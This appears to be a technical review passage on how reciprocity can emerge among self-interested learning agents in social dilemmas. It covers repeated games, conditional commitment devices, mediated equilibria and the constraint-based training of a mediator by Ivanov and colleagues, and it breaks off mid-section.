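# Can reciprocity among learning agents arise from voluntary, incentive-compatible commitment?

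## Social dilemmas, reciprocity and the three proposals

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all the players are worse off if they all defect than if they all cooperate. Economists, biologists and social psychologists have long studied such games. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, now use them to test whether learning agents can cooperate. The agents are usually self-interested, meaning that each learns only from its own reward in the game, and such agents usually end up defecting. An old remedy is reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not. The question is how reciprocity can arise when each agent learns only from its own reward.

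### Two games

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the name and the story about prison sentences come from Albert Tucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study learning agents in a version with these payoffs (the row player's comes first in each cell):

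| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 7 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 0 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 5 either way, so it dominates cooperating, and the row player needs to know only its own payoffs to choose it. The column player reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0, when they could each have had 2 by cooperating.

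In the table, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 5 and raises the other player's by 7. Each act of cooperation therefore adds 2 to social welfare, the sum of all the agents' rewards.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of $N$ agents either contributes one unit to a common pot ($c_i = 1$) or keeps it ($c_i = 0$). The game multiplies the pot by a number $n$, with $1 < n < N$, and splits the result equally among everyone, contributors or not. Agent $i$'s reward is

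$$r_i = \frac{n}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j - c_i .$$

An agent who contributes gets back $n/N$ of its own unit, which is less than 1, so it loses by contributing whatever the others do. If everybody contributes, though, each agent earns $n - 1$, which is more than 0. With three agents and a multiplier of 2, one agent's reward looks like this:

| | Neither other contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
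|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Keep** | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Each payoff in the bottom row is 1/3 higher than the one above it. The 4/3 in the corner is the reward for free-riding, which means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing. If the multiplier stays the same, the incentive to free-ride grows with group size. With ten agents and a multiplier of 2, a contributor gets back only a fifth of its unit.

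Some collective problems do not have this structure. In an election, for example, supporters benefit only if enough of them vote. A supporter whose vote would decide the result gains by voting, so staying at home is not a dominant strategy.

### Equilibrium and incentives

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who alone switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 0 to −5. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to defection raises its payoff from 2 to 7.

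Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if following it is in each participant's own interest. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of an auction designed to award an item to whoever values it most. If the designer simply asks for valuations and gives the item away to the highest bidder for free, nobody has a reason to answer truthfully. They also note that an engineer can write a self-driving car's rewards, but nobody can write those of the people who use it. A bare instruction to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is not incentive-compatible, because a player can gain 5 points by disobeying it.

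### Repetition and tit-for-tat

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. The simplest way to do so is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Suppose that the game continues with probability $p$ after every round, and that your opponent plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating now lowers your payoff this round by 5, but it also changes your opponent's next move from defection to cooperation, which raises your payoff by 7 if there is a next round. Cooperating is therefore better when $7p > 5$, that is, when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At that threshold, the game lasts 3.5 rounds on average. If $p$ is 0.9, the expected total payoff is 20 for steady cooperation and 7 for steady defection. If $p$ is 0.5, the figures are 4 and 7, so defection is better.

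The uncertain end matters because if both players know that round 100 is the last, they have no future to protect in that round and they defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people mostly ignore this argument and cooperate until the last few rounds, which suggests that it assumes too much about what players know of each other's rationality. Impatience has a similar effect. Swistak (2025) explains in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that only inefficient equilibria remain when players heavily discount future payoffs.

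Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to Robert Axelrod, who invited game theorists in the early 1980s to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Tit-for-tat won, and then won a second tournament against a field of 63 entrants who had all seen the first results. Axelrod put this down to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and it is easy for other programs to predict. No strategy is best against every possible field, though, and constant defection does better than tit-for-tat against opponents who ignore the past.

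Repeating the game does not remove the bad outcome either, because two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, however long the game. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that the repeated game has an equilibrium for any frequency of mutual cooperation from never to always. Theory therefore does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and for learning agents that depends on how they learn.

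### How the agents learn

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that two-by-two tables are a very limited model of social dilemmas. Researchers model richer dilemmas as Markov games. In each state of the game, every agent observes some or all of the state, and all the agents act at once. Their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state.

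An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action for each observation. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Discounting has much the same mathematical effect as the chance that a repeated game will stop. The value function gives the agent's expected return from a given observation if all agents keep their current policies.

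Policy-gradient methods change the policy in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the expected return. Actor-critic training is a common way of doing this. The actor is the policy and the critic is an estimate $V$ of the value function, and both are usually neural networks. After moving from observation $o$ to observation $o'$ and receiving reward $r$, the agent computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(o') - V(o),$$

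which is how much better things went than the critic expected. Training adjusts the critic to make the square of $\delta$ smaller. It makes the action just taken more likely if $\delta$ was positive and less likely if it was negative. In independent learning, each agent does all this with its own networks and its own experience.

Suppose two such agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the first cooperating with probability $x$ and the second with probability $y$. The first agent's expected reward is $7y - 5x$. It controls only $x$, and its reward falls by 5 per unit increase in $x$, whatever $y$ is. The second agent's cooperation raises the first agent's reward but doesn't affect what the first agent learns. The sum of the two rewards is $2x + 2y$, which rises by 2 per unit increase in $x$, so training on social welfare would push the first agent towards cooperation, while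 training on its own reward pushes it towards defection.

Experiments bear this out. When Ivanov and colleagues trained two independent actor-critic agents on this game, the agents ended up cooperating with probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001. Three agents in the public goods game with a multiplier of 2 earned an average reward of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Modern actor-critic methods still optimise only each agent's own return (*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, 2026), so more refined training of the same kind is unlikely to help. Agents can be slow to reach mutual defection, however. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), learners with no memory of earlier rounds took much longer to reach it when there was little to gain from defecting, though they did so even when the gain was only 7%.

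### Why repetition is often not enough

Agents with a memory don't reliably learn tit-for-tat by themselves. Cooperative equilibria exist in the repeated game, but *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) calls them "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that maximise their own reward. An early experiment in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) gave policy-gradient learners a memory of the previous round and started them as if both had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged robustly only when the payoffs made it the dominant action, which meant the game was no longer a social dilemma.

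Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) give the clearest explanation in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. They describe a player by two numbers, the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperated and the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. The first minus the second is the player's degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for constant cooperation and constant defection, which don't respond to the partner's moves. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a learner gains by cooperating more only if its partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it gives. With a cost of 5 and a benefit of 7, this threshold is again 5/7 because, as before, the learner gives up 5 and gets back 7 times its partner's degree of reciprocity.

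This condition is hard to meet. A partner that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 30% of the time after defection scores 0.6, and a selfish learner learns to defect even against this fairly reciprocal partner. Agents that begin with random habits score 0 on average. As each agent drifts towards constant defection, it responds less to what its partners do, which gives them even less reason to cooperate.

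*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) claimed that simple gradient learners will always learn mutual defection, which now looks too strong. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 agents in which the cost of cooperating was half the benefit. A population with a single learning rate ended in constant defection, but one with widely varying rates reached generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. The slow learners were still reciprocating strongly after all the agents had stopped forgiving, and this was enough to move the population back towards cooperation.

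Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, report another exception. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation and usually picks the better one. With a memory of one round, two such learners have three possible equilibria:

- both always defect;
- both cooperate only after a round in which both cooperated;
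- both cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice, and defect otherwise.

Meylahn and Schäfer let the learners keep experimenting forever, so play never settles. They found that for some payoffs and learning settings, the pair plays cooperative strategies most of the time.

Both exceptions come from simulations of the two-player game in which players remember only one round, and both depend on the details of the learning process. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), self-interested learners can also come to cooperate if they can choose their partners, but defection takes over if matching is random. Self-interested learners therefore usually defect, but not always.

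### Conditional cooperation and the three proposals

Ivanov and colleagues divide research on cooperation between learning agents into work on unconditional cooperation, which aims only to maximise social welfare, and work on conditional cooperation, which also requires the result to be an equilibrium, so that no agent could do better for itself by deviating. The equilibrium requirement matters because a self-interested partner can take 7 in every round from an agent that always cooperates.

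Other researchers use "conditional" to describe behaviour, meaning that an agent cooperates if and only if others do. The two meanings do not always coincide. Suppose an outside authority fines every defector 6 points. Cooperating is then the dominant action and universal cooperation is an equilibrium, but nobody is reciprocating, because each agent would cooperate whatever the others did.

There are three main proposals for making self-interested learners cooperate on condition that others do:

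1. Give the agents a commitment that they are free to refuse, such as the mediator of Ivanov and colleagues, a trusted party that acts for the agents who delegate to it and only for them.
2. Build concern for others or a reciprocal rule into the agents, either through reward sharing, which trains an agent on a mixture of its own and other agents' rewards, or through a designed strategy like that of Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, which decides whether to cooperate by looking at the agent's own past rewards.
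3. Leave the game as it is and rely on learning methods that discover reciprocal strategies, whether through opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what others learn, or through ordinary training against a varied set of partners, as Weis, Wołczyk, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, propose.

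## Commitment devices in game theory

The first proposal is a commitment that agents are free to refuse. It builds on Thomas Schelling's observation in the 1950s that players can sometimes do better by giving up part of their freedom. If you send someone to play a game for you with an instruction you cannot revoke, your opponents may change their behaviour in response. In the prisoner's dilemma, this helps only if your commitment depends on what the other player commits to.

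### One-sided commitment

Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studies games with two stages. In the first stage, each player can publicly rule out some of its own actions. In the second, the players play the game with the actions they have left. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, gives a simple example in which this works:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

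The row player gets a higher payoff from b whatever the column player does, and the column player does best by matching the row player. Without commitment, both choose b and get a payoff of 1. If the row player rules out b in advance, the column player's best reply is a, and both get 2. Ruling out b helps the row player because the column player's best action depends on what the row player does.

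Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The column player does best to defect whatever the row player does, so a row player who rules out defection gets −5 instead of the 0 it could have had by defecting. The column player would not then rule out defection too, because it would rather keep the option and collect 7. Ishii shows that several rounds of commitment can achieve more than a single round can in some games, but in this one a player who can still defect always will, so the other player gains nothing by giving up the option.

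That conclusion holds for a single round. If the game is repeated a known number of times, the usual argument is that the players will defect throughout, but Renou's *Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma* (1998) shows that the power to commit can lead them to an efficient result. It adds an opening round in which players can bind themselves to a subset of their strategies. If enough repetitions follow, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate in every one of them. A strategy for a repeated game includes responses to the other player's earlier moves, so each player can unilaterally restrict how they will respond to those moves.

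### Conditional commitment

In a single round, players have no earlier moves to respond to, so the condition has to be part of the commitment itself, such as "I will cooperate if you commit to doing the same." Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, point out that legal contracts work this way, since each party's commitment depends on the other's. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price is also a conditional commitment. If every shop in a market makes that promise, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for each of them, a form of cooperation among sellers at their customers' expense.

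Conditional promises can fail to determine a single outcome when they refer to each other. Suppose two shops each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma each promise to copy the other's move, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection fit their promises. If one player promises to copy and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits both promises.

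Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment and not to the action that comes out of it. Player $i$ chooses a commitment device $d_i$ from a set $D_i$. Each device has a rule $r_{d_i}$ that assigns one action to every device the opponent might choose. The players choose their devices simultaneously, and their actions are then

$$r_{d_1}(d_2) \quad\text{and}\quad r_{d_2}(d_1).$$

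Every pair of devices therefore produces exactly one pair of actions. Under this rule, the shops' advertisements would be inadmissible until they specified the price a shop would charge if its competitor ran an identical advertisement.

The devices must also be voluntary. For every action in the original game, each player has a neutral device that simply takes that action, and the opponent's devices cannot distinguish between these neutral devices. A player can therefore decline to commit without revealing its action in advance.

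In one of their examples, two divorcing spouses face a prisoner's dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who has no lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, both sides cooperate. If either spouse chose anything else, the other's lawyer would be aggressive instead, so neither gains by switching. The threat is the same as in tit-for-tat, but it works within a single round.

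### What the folk theorem proves

The theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of actions. It uses the idea of an individually rational payoff, which is one at least as high as

$$\min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_{-i}$ are the two players' strategies, which can be random. The expression is the lowest payoff the opponent can force on player $i$ when player $i$ responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this payoff is 0, because a player can always defect.

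Kalai and colleagues prove that for each game, a single set of voluntary devices can support every outcome in which both players' payoffs are individually rational, including outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices. An outcome is supported if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose devices. The folk theorem for repeated games covers the same range of payoffs, so conditional commitment can support in one round payoffs that would otherwise require repeated play.

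In the proof, each device consists of a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players name the same plan, the devices add the two numbers, keep the fractional part of the sum, and use it to draw a pair of actions from the plan. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions. In equilibrium, each player picks its number at random, so the other player can't bias the draw. Each player also chooses a fallback action that holds the other to its lowest individually rational payoff, so neither gains by naming a different plan.

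The shared lottery matters in games where the players have to take turns winning. In one example, each player either fights or gives way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. No single pair of actions gives both players more than 2, but a fair lottery over who gives way gives each player 5 on average.

The many outcomes that the theorem supports include bad ones. Suppose a plan for the prisoner's dilemma has both players cooperate with probability 5/7, and otherwise has the row player defect while the column player cooperates. The row player's average payoff is 24/7, or about 3.4, and the column player's is 0. The column player would also get 0 by refusing, so this plan is an equilibrium too, as is neither player ever committing. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a huge stock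 of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think it fairly likely that the two would manage this if they could talk first, but the theorem does not model that conversation.

The result extends to more than two players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends it to players with private information, provided the outcome also gives them no reason to misrepresent what they know.

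In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a closely related idea, program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else then faces defection, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise independently but have no shared lottery. Kalai and colleagues calculate that, in a close variant of the fighting game, the highest equal payoff is 3⅛ with program equilibrium and 5 with their own devices.

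### Mediators

With commitment devices and programs, each player has to find a commitment that fits the other's, while a mediator offers everyone the same commitment. *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006; journal version 2009) describes a mediator as a reliable entity that asks agents for the right to play on their behalf and then behaves in a way it has specified in advance. Agents can always refuse and play the game directly.

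The definition has three parts:

- Each agent $i$ has a set of messages $M_i$. Sending one of them gives the mediator the right to choose the agent's action, which in this context is what it means to commit.
- The agents who commit form the coalition $S$.
- For every possible coalition and every combination of messages $m_S$ from its members, the mediator has a joint strategy $c_S(m_S)$, a probability distribution over the members' combined actions.

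A minimal mediator gives each agent only one possible message to send, so an agent can commit or play for itself but cannot attach conditions or ask for particular treatment. The mediator's behaviour is therefore one joint strategy for each coalition of agents that commit. A mediated equilibrium is a situation in which everyone commits and no single agent gains by refusing.

A mediator has much less power than a government. In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz do not let the mediator ban actions or make agents pay, since one that could see every action and impose unlimited fines could trivially produce any outcome. Mediators also differ in what they can observe. Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator sees which agents have refused to use it, but not what those agents do. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz mostly study one that also sees the refusers' actions, as a network router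 might when messages pass through it.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a third action

In the prisoner's dilemma, a minimal mediator adds one action, Commit. Suppose that it cooperates for both players if both commit and defects on behalf of a player who commits alone. The game becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −5, 7 | −5, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, −5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
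| **Commit** | 7, −5 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The mediator gives players new ways to reach the original game's results without changing any payoffs. Every cell of the larger table therefore contains a result from the original game.

If the column player chooses Cooperate, the row player earns 2 from Cooperate and 7 from either Defect or Commit, because under Commit the mediator defects for the row player. If the column player chooses Defect, Commit and Defect both earn 0 and Cooperate earns −5. If the column player chooses Commit, Commit earns 2, Defect earns 0 and Cooperate earns −5. So Commit always beats Cooperate, and it weakly dominates Defect, which means that it is never worse than Defect and sometimes better, in this case when the column player also commits.

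If both players commit, a player who switches to Defect lowers its payoff from 2 to 0, so mutual commitment is an equilibrium. If both defect, a player who switches to Commit still gets 0, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. There are no others, because Cooperate is always worse than Defect, and Commit is strictly better than Defect if there is any chance that the other player will commit.

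An outside party could break the tie by promising money, which a mediator that only chooses actions cannot do. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe earlier work showing that a backer who credibly promises payments can turn any Nash equilibrium into an equilibrium in dominant strategies, without paying anything when the players behave as intended. Here the backer could promise one point to any player who commits when the other does not. Commit would then earn 8 against Cooperate, 1 against Defect and 2 against Commit, the best available payoff in each case. Since both players would commit, neither would collect the point.

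### Acting and recommending

The mediator solves the dilemma because a player who refuses to use it changes what the other player does. A mediator that only gave advice, like the one in Robert Aumann's 1974 theory of correlated equilibrium, would not have this effect. Aumann's mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its own action, and the players then decide whether to follow the advice. In a correlated equilibrium, each player does best by following it if the others do.

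Advice can help drivers who meet at a crossroads, because each wants to stop if the other is going. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A player advised to cooperate can earn 5 more by defecting, and the other player already has its own advice and will not react. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore mutual defection. Kalai and colleagues also compare advice with conditional commitment in their fighting game, where fighting is dominant. Each player gets 2 with advice and can get 5 with conditional commitment.

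This is also why the mediator's reliability matters so much. An adviser only has to give advice worth following, but a mediator that acts for agents has to carry out its threat against those who refuse, even when doing so harms those who accepted.

### Why symmetric games have a good mediated equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma is a symmetric game, meaning that the players have the same actions and the rules treat them alike. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that every such game has a mediated equilibrium that maximises social welfare. One way to see why is to construct the mediator.

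Let $N$ be the number of agents and $W$ the highest total payoff they can reach. If everyone commits, the mediator chooses actions that produce $W$ and assigns the roles at random, so each agent gets $W/N$ on average. The mediator needs a threat that limits a lone refuser's payoff to at most $W/N$, whatever the refuser does.

Imagine first that the mediator knew the refuser's strategy, which may be a random mix of actions. It could have all the other agents play the same mix. Everyone would then be in the same position and expect the same payoff. The total cannot exceed $W$, so the refuser could not expect more than $W/N$. In reality the mediator has to choose without knowing the refuser's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this makes no difference. Because the mediator acts for all the other agents together, it and the refuser are like two players in a contest over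 the refuser's payoff $u$, and

$$\min_{\xi}\max_{p}\, u(p,\xi) \;=\; \max_{p}\min_{\xi}\, u(p,\xi) \;\le\; \frac{W}{N},$$

where $p$ is the refuser's strategy and $\xi$ is the mediator's joint strategy for everyone else. The right-hand side of the equation is the case in which the mediator knows $p$, and the left-hand side is the case in which it does not. One joint strategy therefore works against every action the refuser could take.

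In the public goods game, the threat is that the mediator contributes for nobody if any agent refuses to commit. If everyone commits, it contributes for all of them. With three agents and a multiplier of 2, each agent gets a payoff of 1 if all commit, while a lone refuser gets 0 if it keeps its unit and −1/3 if it contributes.

Carrying out this threat, however, hurts the agents who committed. If one of the three agents refuses, the two in the coalition each earn 1/3 if the mediator contributes for them and nothing if it does not. But if it contributes, the refuser earns 4/3, more than the 1 it would get by committing. A mediator that always did the best it could for its current coalition would therefore make refusal profitable. This conflict does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is both the threat that deters refusal and the best move for a player who commits alone.

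### What is left for learning

An existence theorem shows that a suitable mediator and a good equilibrium are possible, but learning agents still have to find the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, suppose that the other agent commits with probability $q$ and otherwise defects. Committing earns the learner $2q$ on average and defecting earns 0, so the learner has a reason to commit whenever $q$ is above zero. This condition is far easier to meet than the one for reciprocity in the repeated game, where a partner's degree of reciprocity had to exceed 5/7. An agent also loses nothing by committing alone, but loses 5 by cooperating alone.

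Early training should favour Commit. Against an opponent that picks each of the three actions equally often, Commit earns 3 on average, Defect earns 7/3 and Cooperate earns −8/3. Learners should quickly abandon Cooperate, and whether they then learn to commit depends on Commit's advantage over Defect, which is $2q$. If both agents drift towards Defect early on, $q$ falls and the incentive to commit shrinks. At $q = 0$ the incentive vanishes, so two agents who always defect get no signal to switch to Commit.

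Larger groups make this harder. In the public goods game with the all-or-nothing mediator and a multiplier of 2, an agent gains from committing only if all the others commit. If there are $N$ agents and each of the others commits with probability $q$ and otherwise keeps its unit, the average gain from committing is $q^{N-1}$. When $q$ is 1/2, the average gain is 1/4 for three agents and 1/512 for ten. Learners can therefore have a much weaker incentive to move toward the equilibrium in one game than in another, even if the two equilibria are equally good.

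The theory also takes the mediator's strategy as given. Someone has to work out what the mediator should do for every coalition, and ten agents can form 1,023. This is manageable in a one-round game with two actions but much harder in a game with many states, which is why the mediator is trained too.

### Groups that refuse together

In a mediated equilibrium, no single agent gains by refusing the mediator, but two or more agents might gain by refusing together and coordinating what they do next. Aumann's concept of strong equilibrium, from 1959, requires that no group of players can change their plans together in a way that makes every member better off. Mutual defection in the original prisoner's dilemma is not a strong equilibrium, since both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. Monderer and Tennenholtz observe that strong equilibria rarely exist, but they show that a rich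 class of settings has a strong mediated equilibrium, which is a strong equilibrium of the game with the mediator added.

Mutual commitment in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, because no joint change can give both players more than 2. Full commitment in the public goods game also qualifies if the mediator uses the all-or-nothing threat. If a group of $s$ agents refuses, each member earns 0 if they all keep their units and $ns/N - 1$ if they all contribute, where $n$ is the multiplier. No other plan gives the group a higher average than the better of these two. Unless the group includes everyone, both payoffs are less than the $n - 1$ that each member earns under full commitment.

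For other symmetric games, the minimax argument extends to groups of $s$ agents whenever $s$ divides $N$. Suppose the mediator splits the remaining agents into groups of size $s$ and has each group copy the refusers' joint strategy. All the groups then expect the same total, so at least one refuser expects no more than $W/N$ and has no reason to refuse. The argument covers every possible group when there are two agents, but it doesn't cover pairs when there are three.

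Pairs and larger groups can be too strong to punish. Peleg and Procaccia, in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, describe an election with five voters, in which the candidate with the most first choices wins. Candidate *a* wins with two votes, although the other three voters all rank *a* last. If one voter leaves the mediator, the remaining four can punish that voter by electing the candidate he or she likes least. But if the three who rank *a* last leave together and vote for *b*, *b* wins, and the two voters still with the mediator cannot prevent it.

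More information gives the mediator more power. The main result of Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* is that some better-informed mediators can reach fair and efficient outcomes that withstand group deviations in a very wide class of games. This class includes games, such as the public goods game, in which all agents have the same options and those who make the same choice get the same payoff.

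In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz set a still higher standard, under which committing must be the best choice for every group, whatever everyone outside it does. Mutual commitment in the prisoner's dilemma meets this standard with a mediator that knows only who has committed. They argue that the prisoner's dilemma is, in a sense, the only game where so little information is enough. They also show that in job scheduling, network design and several other classes of games, even a fully informed mediator cannot meet the standard in general. A mediator's success in the two-player prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence about what it can do in other games.

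## Training a mediator that self-interested agents choose

Monderer and Tennenholtz take the mediator's behaviour as given. Ivanov and colleagues instead train the mediator by reinforcement learning, at the same time as the agents who decide whether to use it. Nobody tells the agents to commit; they still learn from their own rewards, and committing is one more action they can choose.

The method is meant to derive reciprocity from incentive compatibility. A self-interested agent will commit only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by refusing. To keep everyone in the coalition, a mediator must therefore make membership worthwhile and limit how much outsiders profit from the members' actions. Such a mediator will cooperate on behalf of those who commit and cooperate less when somebody refuses. Ivanov and colleagues call these "properties of reciprocity that naturally emerge from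 the Incentive-Compatibility of our solution". They contrast this with earlier attempts to make agents reciprocate through reward sharing and reciprocity heuristics, which they consider arbitrary. In their system, the mediator withholds cooperation, and the agents only choose whether to commit.

They also claim that any behaviour that emerges is an equilibrium by design, that the mediator is fair to its members, and that the rate of commitment is a general measure of cooperation. Their experiments only partly support these claims.

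### How the agents and the mediator learn

The agents learn independently. Researchers often speed up multi-agent training by letting agents share networks, but Ivanov and colleagues avoid this because it would build in reciprocity. If two agents share a network, any change that makes one exploit the other makes them exploit each other.

In the simplest version, one time step goes like this:

1. Every agent either picks an action from the original game or picks Commit.
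2. The agents who picked Commit form the coalition $C$, and the mediator chooses an action from the original game for each of them.
3. The environment pays out rewards for the combined actions, and the agents and the mediator update their networks.

The mediator acts in place of any agent that commits, so an agent can deviate only by refusing to commit, not by committing and then secretly doing something else.

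The mediator's actor is a single network that takes one coalition member's observation, that member's index and the list of who has committed, and outputs a probability for each of that member's possible actions. Because the coalition is part of the input, the mediator can learn a different policy for every coalition. It chooses each member's action separately, since the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of members. As a result, it can't coordinate members' random choices, for example to make sure that exactly one of two members gives way.

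The mediator's critic takes the coalition and every agent's observation as input and estimates a separate value for each agent, whether or not that agent has committed. It can therefore estimate what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have committed and agent 3 has not. Entering the same observations with only agent 2 in the coalition gives an estimate of what agent 1 would have earned by refusing. Entering them with all three agents in the coalition gives an estimate of what agent 3 would have earned by committing. The critic needs everyone's observations and rewards, but only during training.

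### The two constraints

A naive mediator maximises the welfare of whatever coalition it has. For each member it chooses the policy that gives the highest value of

$$\sum_{j\in C} V_j(o_j, C),$$

where $V_j(o_j,C)$ is agent $j$'s expected return from observation $o_j$ when the coalition is $C$. Nothing in this objective depends on whether the agents want to be in the coalition.

Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints. The incentive-compatibility (IC) constraint concerns agents inside the coalition, who should do at least as well as they would outside:

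$$\mathbb{E}_{C\mid i\in C}\big[V_i(o_i, C)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{C\mid i\in C}\big[V_i(o_i, C\setminus\{i\})\big].$$

The encouragement (E) constraint concerns agents outside the coalition, who should do no better than they would by joining:

$$\mathbb{E}_{C\mid i\notin C}\big[V_i(o_i, C\cup\{i\})\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{C\mid i\notin C}\big[V_i(o_i, C)\big].$$

Here $C\setminus\{i\}$ is the coalition without agent $i$, and $C\cup\{i\}$ is the coalition with agent $i$. Both sides are averages over the coalitions that might form, because an agent must decide whether to commit before it knows who else will.

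In a one-round game where the agents decide independently, agent $i$'s decision does not affect who else commits, so the two inequalities are the same. They still affect training differently. The IC constraint changes what the mediator does for agent $i$ when $i$ has joined, while the E constraint changes what it does for the other members when $i$ has stayed out.

A mediator can always satisfy both constraints by copying what each member would have done alone, since committing then makes no difference. Ivanov and colleagues correctly conclude that a mediated equilibrium always exists, but its existence doesn't guarantee any gain in social welfare, because a mediator that only copies its members adds none.

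### Turning the constraints into rewards

A standard way to maximise something subject to a constraint is to add the constraint to the objective with a weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the weight during training until the constraint holds. When the constrained mediator acts for member $i$, it learns from this mixture of rewards:

$$\sum_{j\in C} r_j \;+\; \lambda^{ic}_i\, r_i \;-\; \sum_{j\notin C}\lambda^{e}_j\, r_j .$$

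The first sum is the coalition's total reward, and a naive mediator maximizes only this sum. The weight $\lambda^{ic}_i$ gives extra importance to the member whose action the mediator is choosing, and the weights $\lambda^{e}_j$ penalize the mediator for the outsiders' rewards.

After each round of training, the weights change according to

$$\log\lambda^{ic}_i \leftarrow \log\lambda^{ic}_i-\alpha\big[V_i(C)-V_i(C\setminus\{i\})\big],$$

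$$\log\lambda^{e}_j \leftarrow \log\lambda^{e}_j-\alpha\big[V_j(C\cup\{j\})-V_j(C)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate, 0.001 in the experiments. Each bracket is the critic's estimate of what the agent gains by committing. If the agent would do better by refusing, the bracket is negative and the weight goes up. If the agent already has a reason to commit, the weight goes down. This procedure is called dual gradient descent, and updating the logarithm keeps the weights positive. In principle each weight could vary with the agent's observation, but Ivanov and colleagues use a single number per agent for the whole game.

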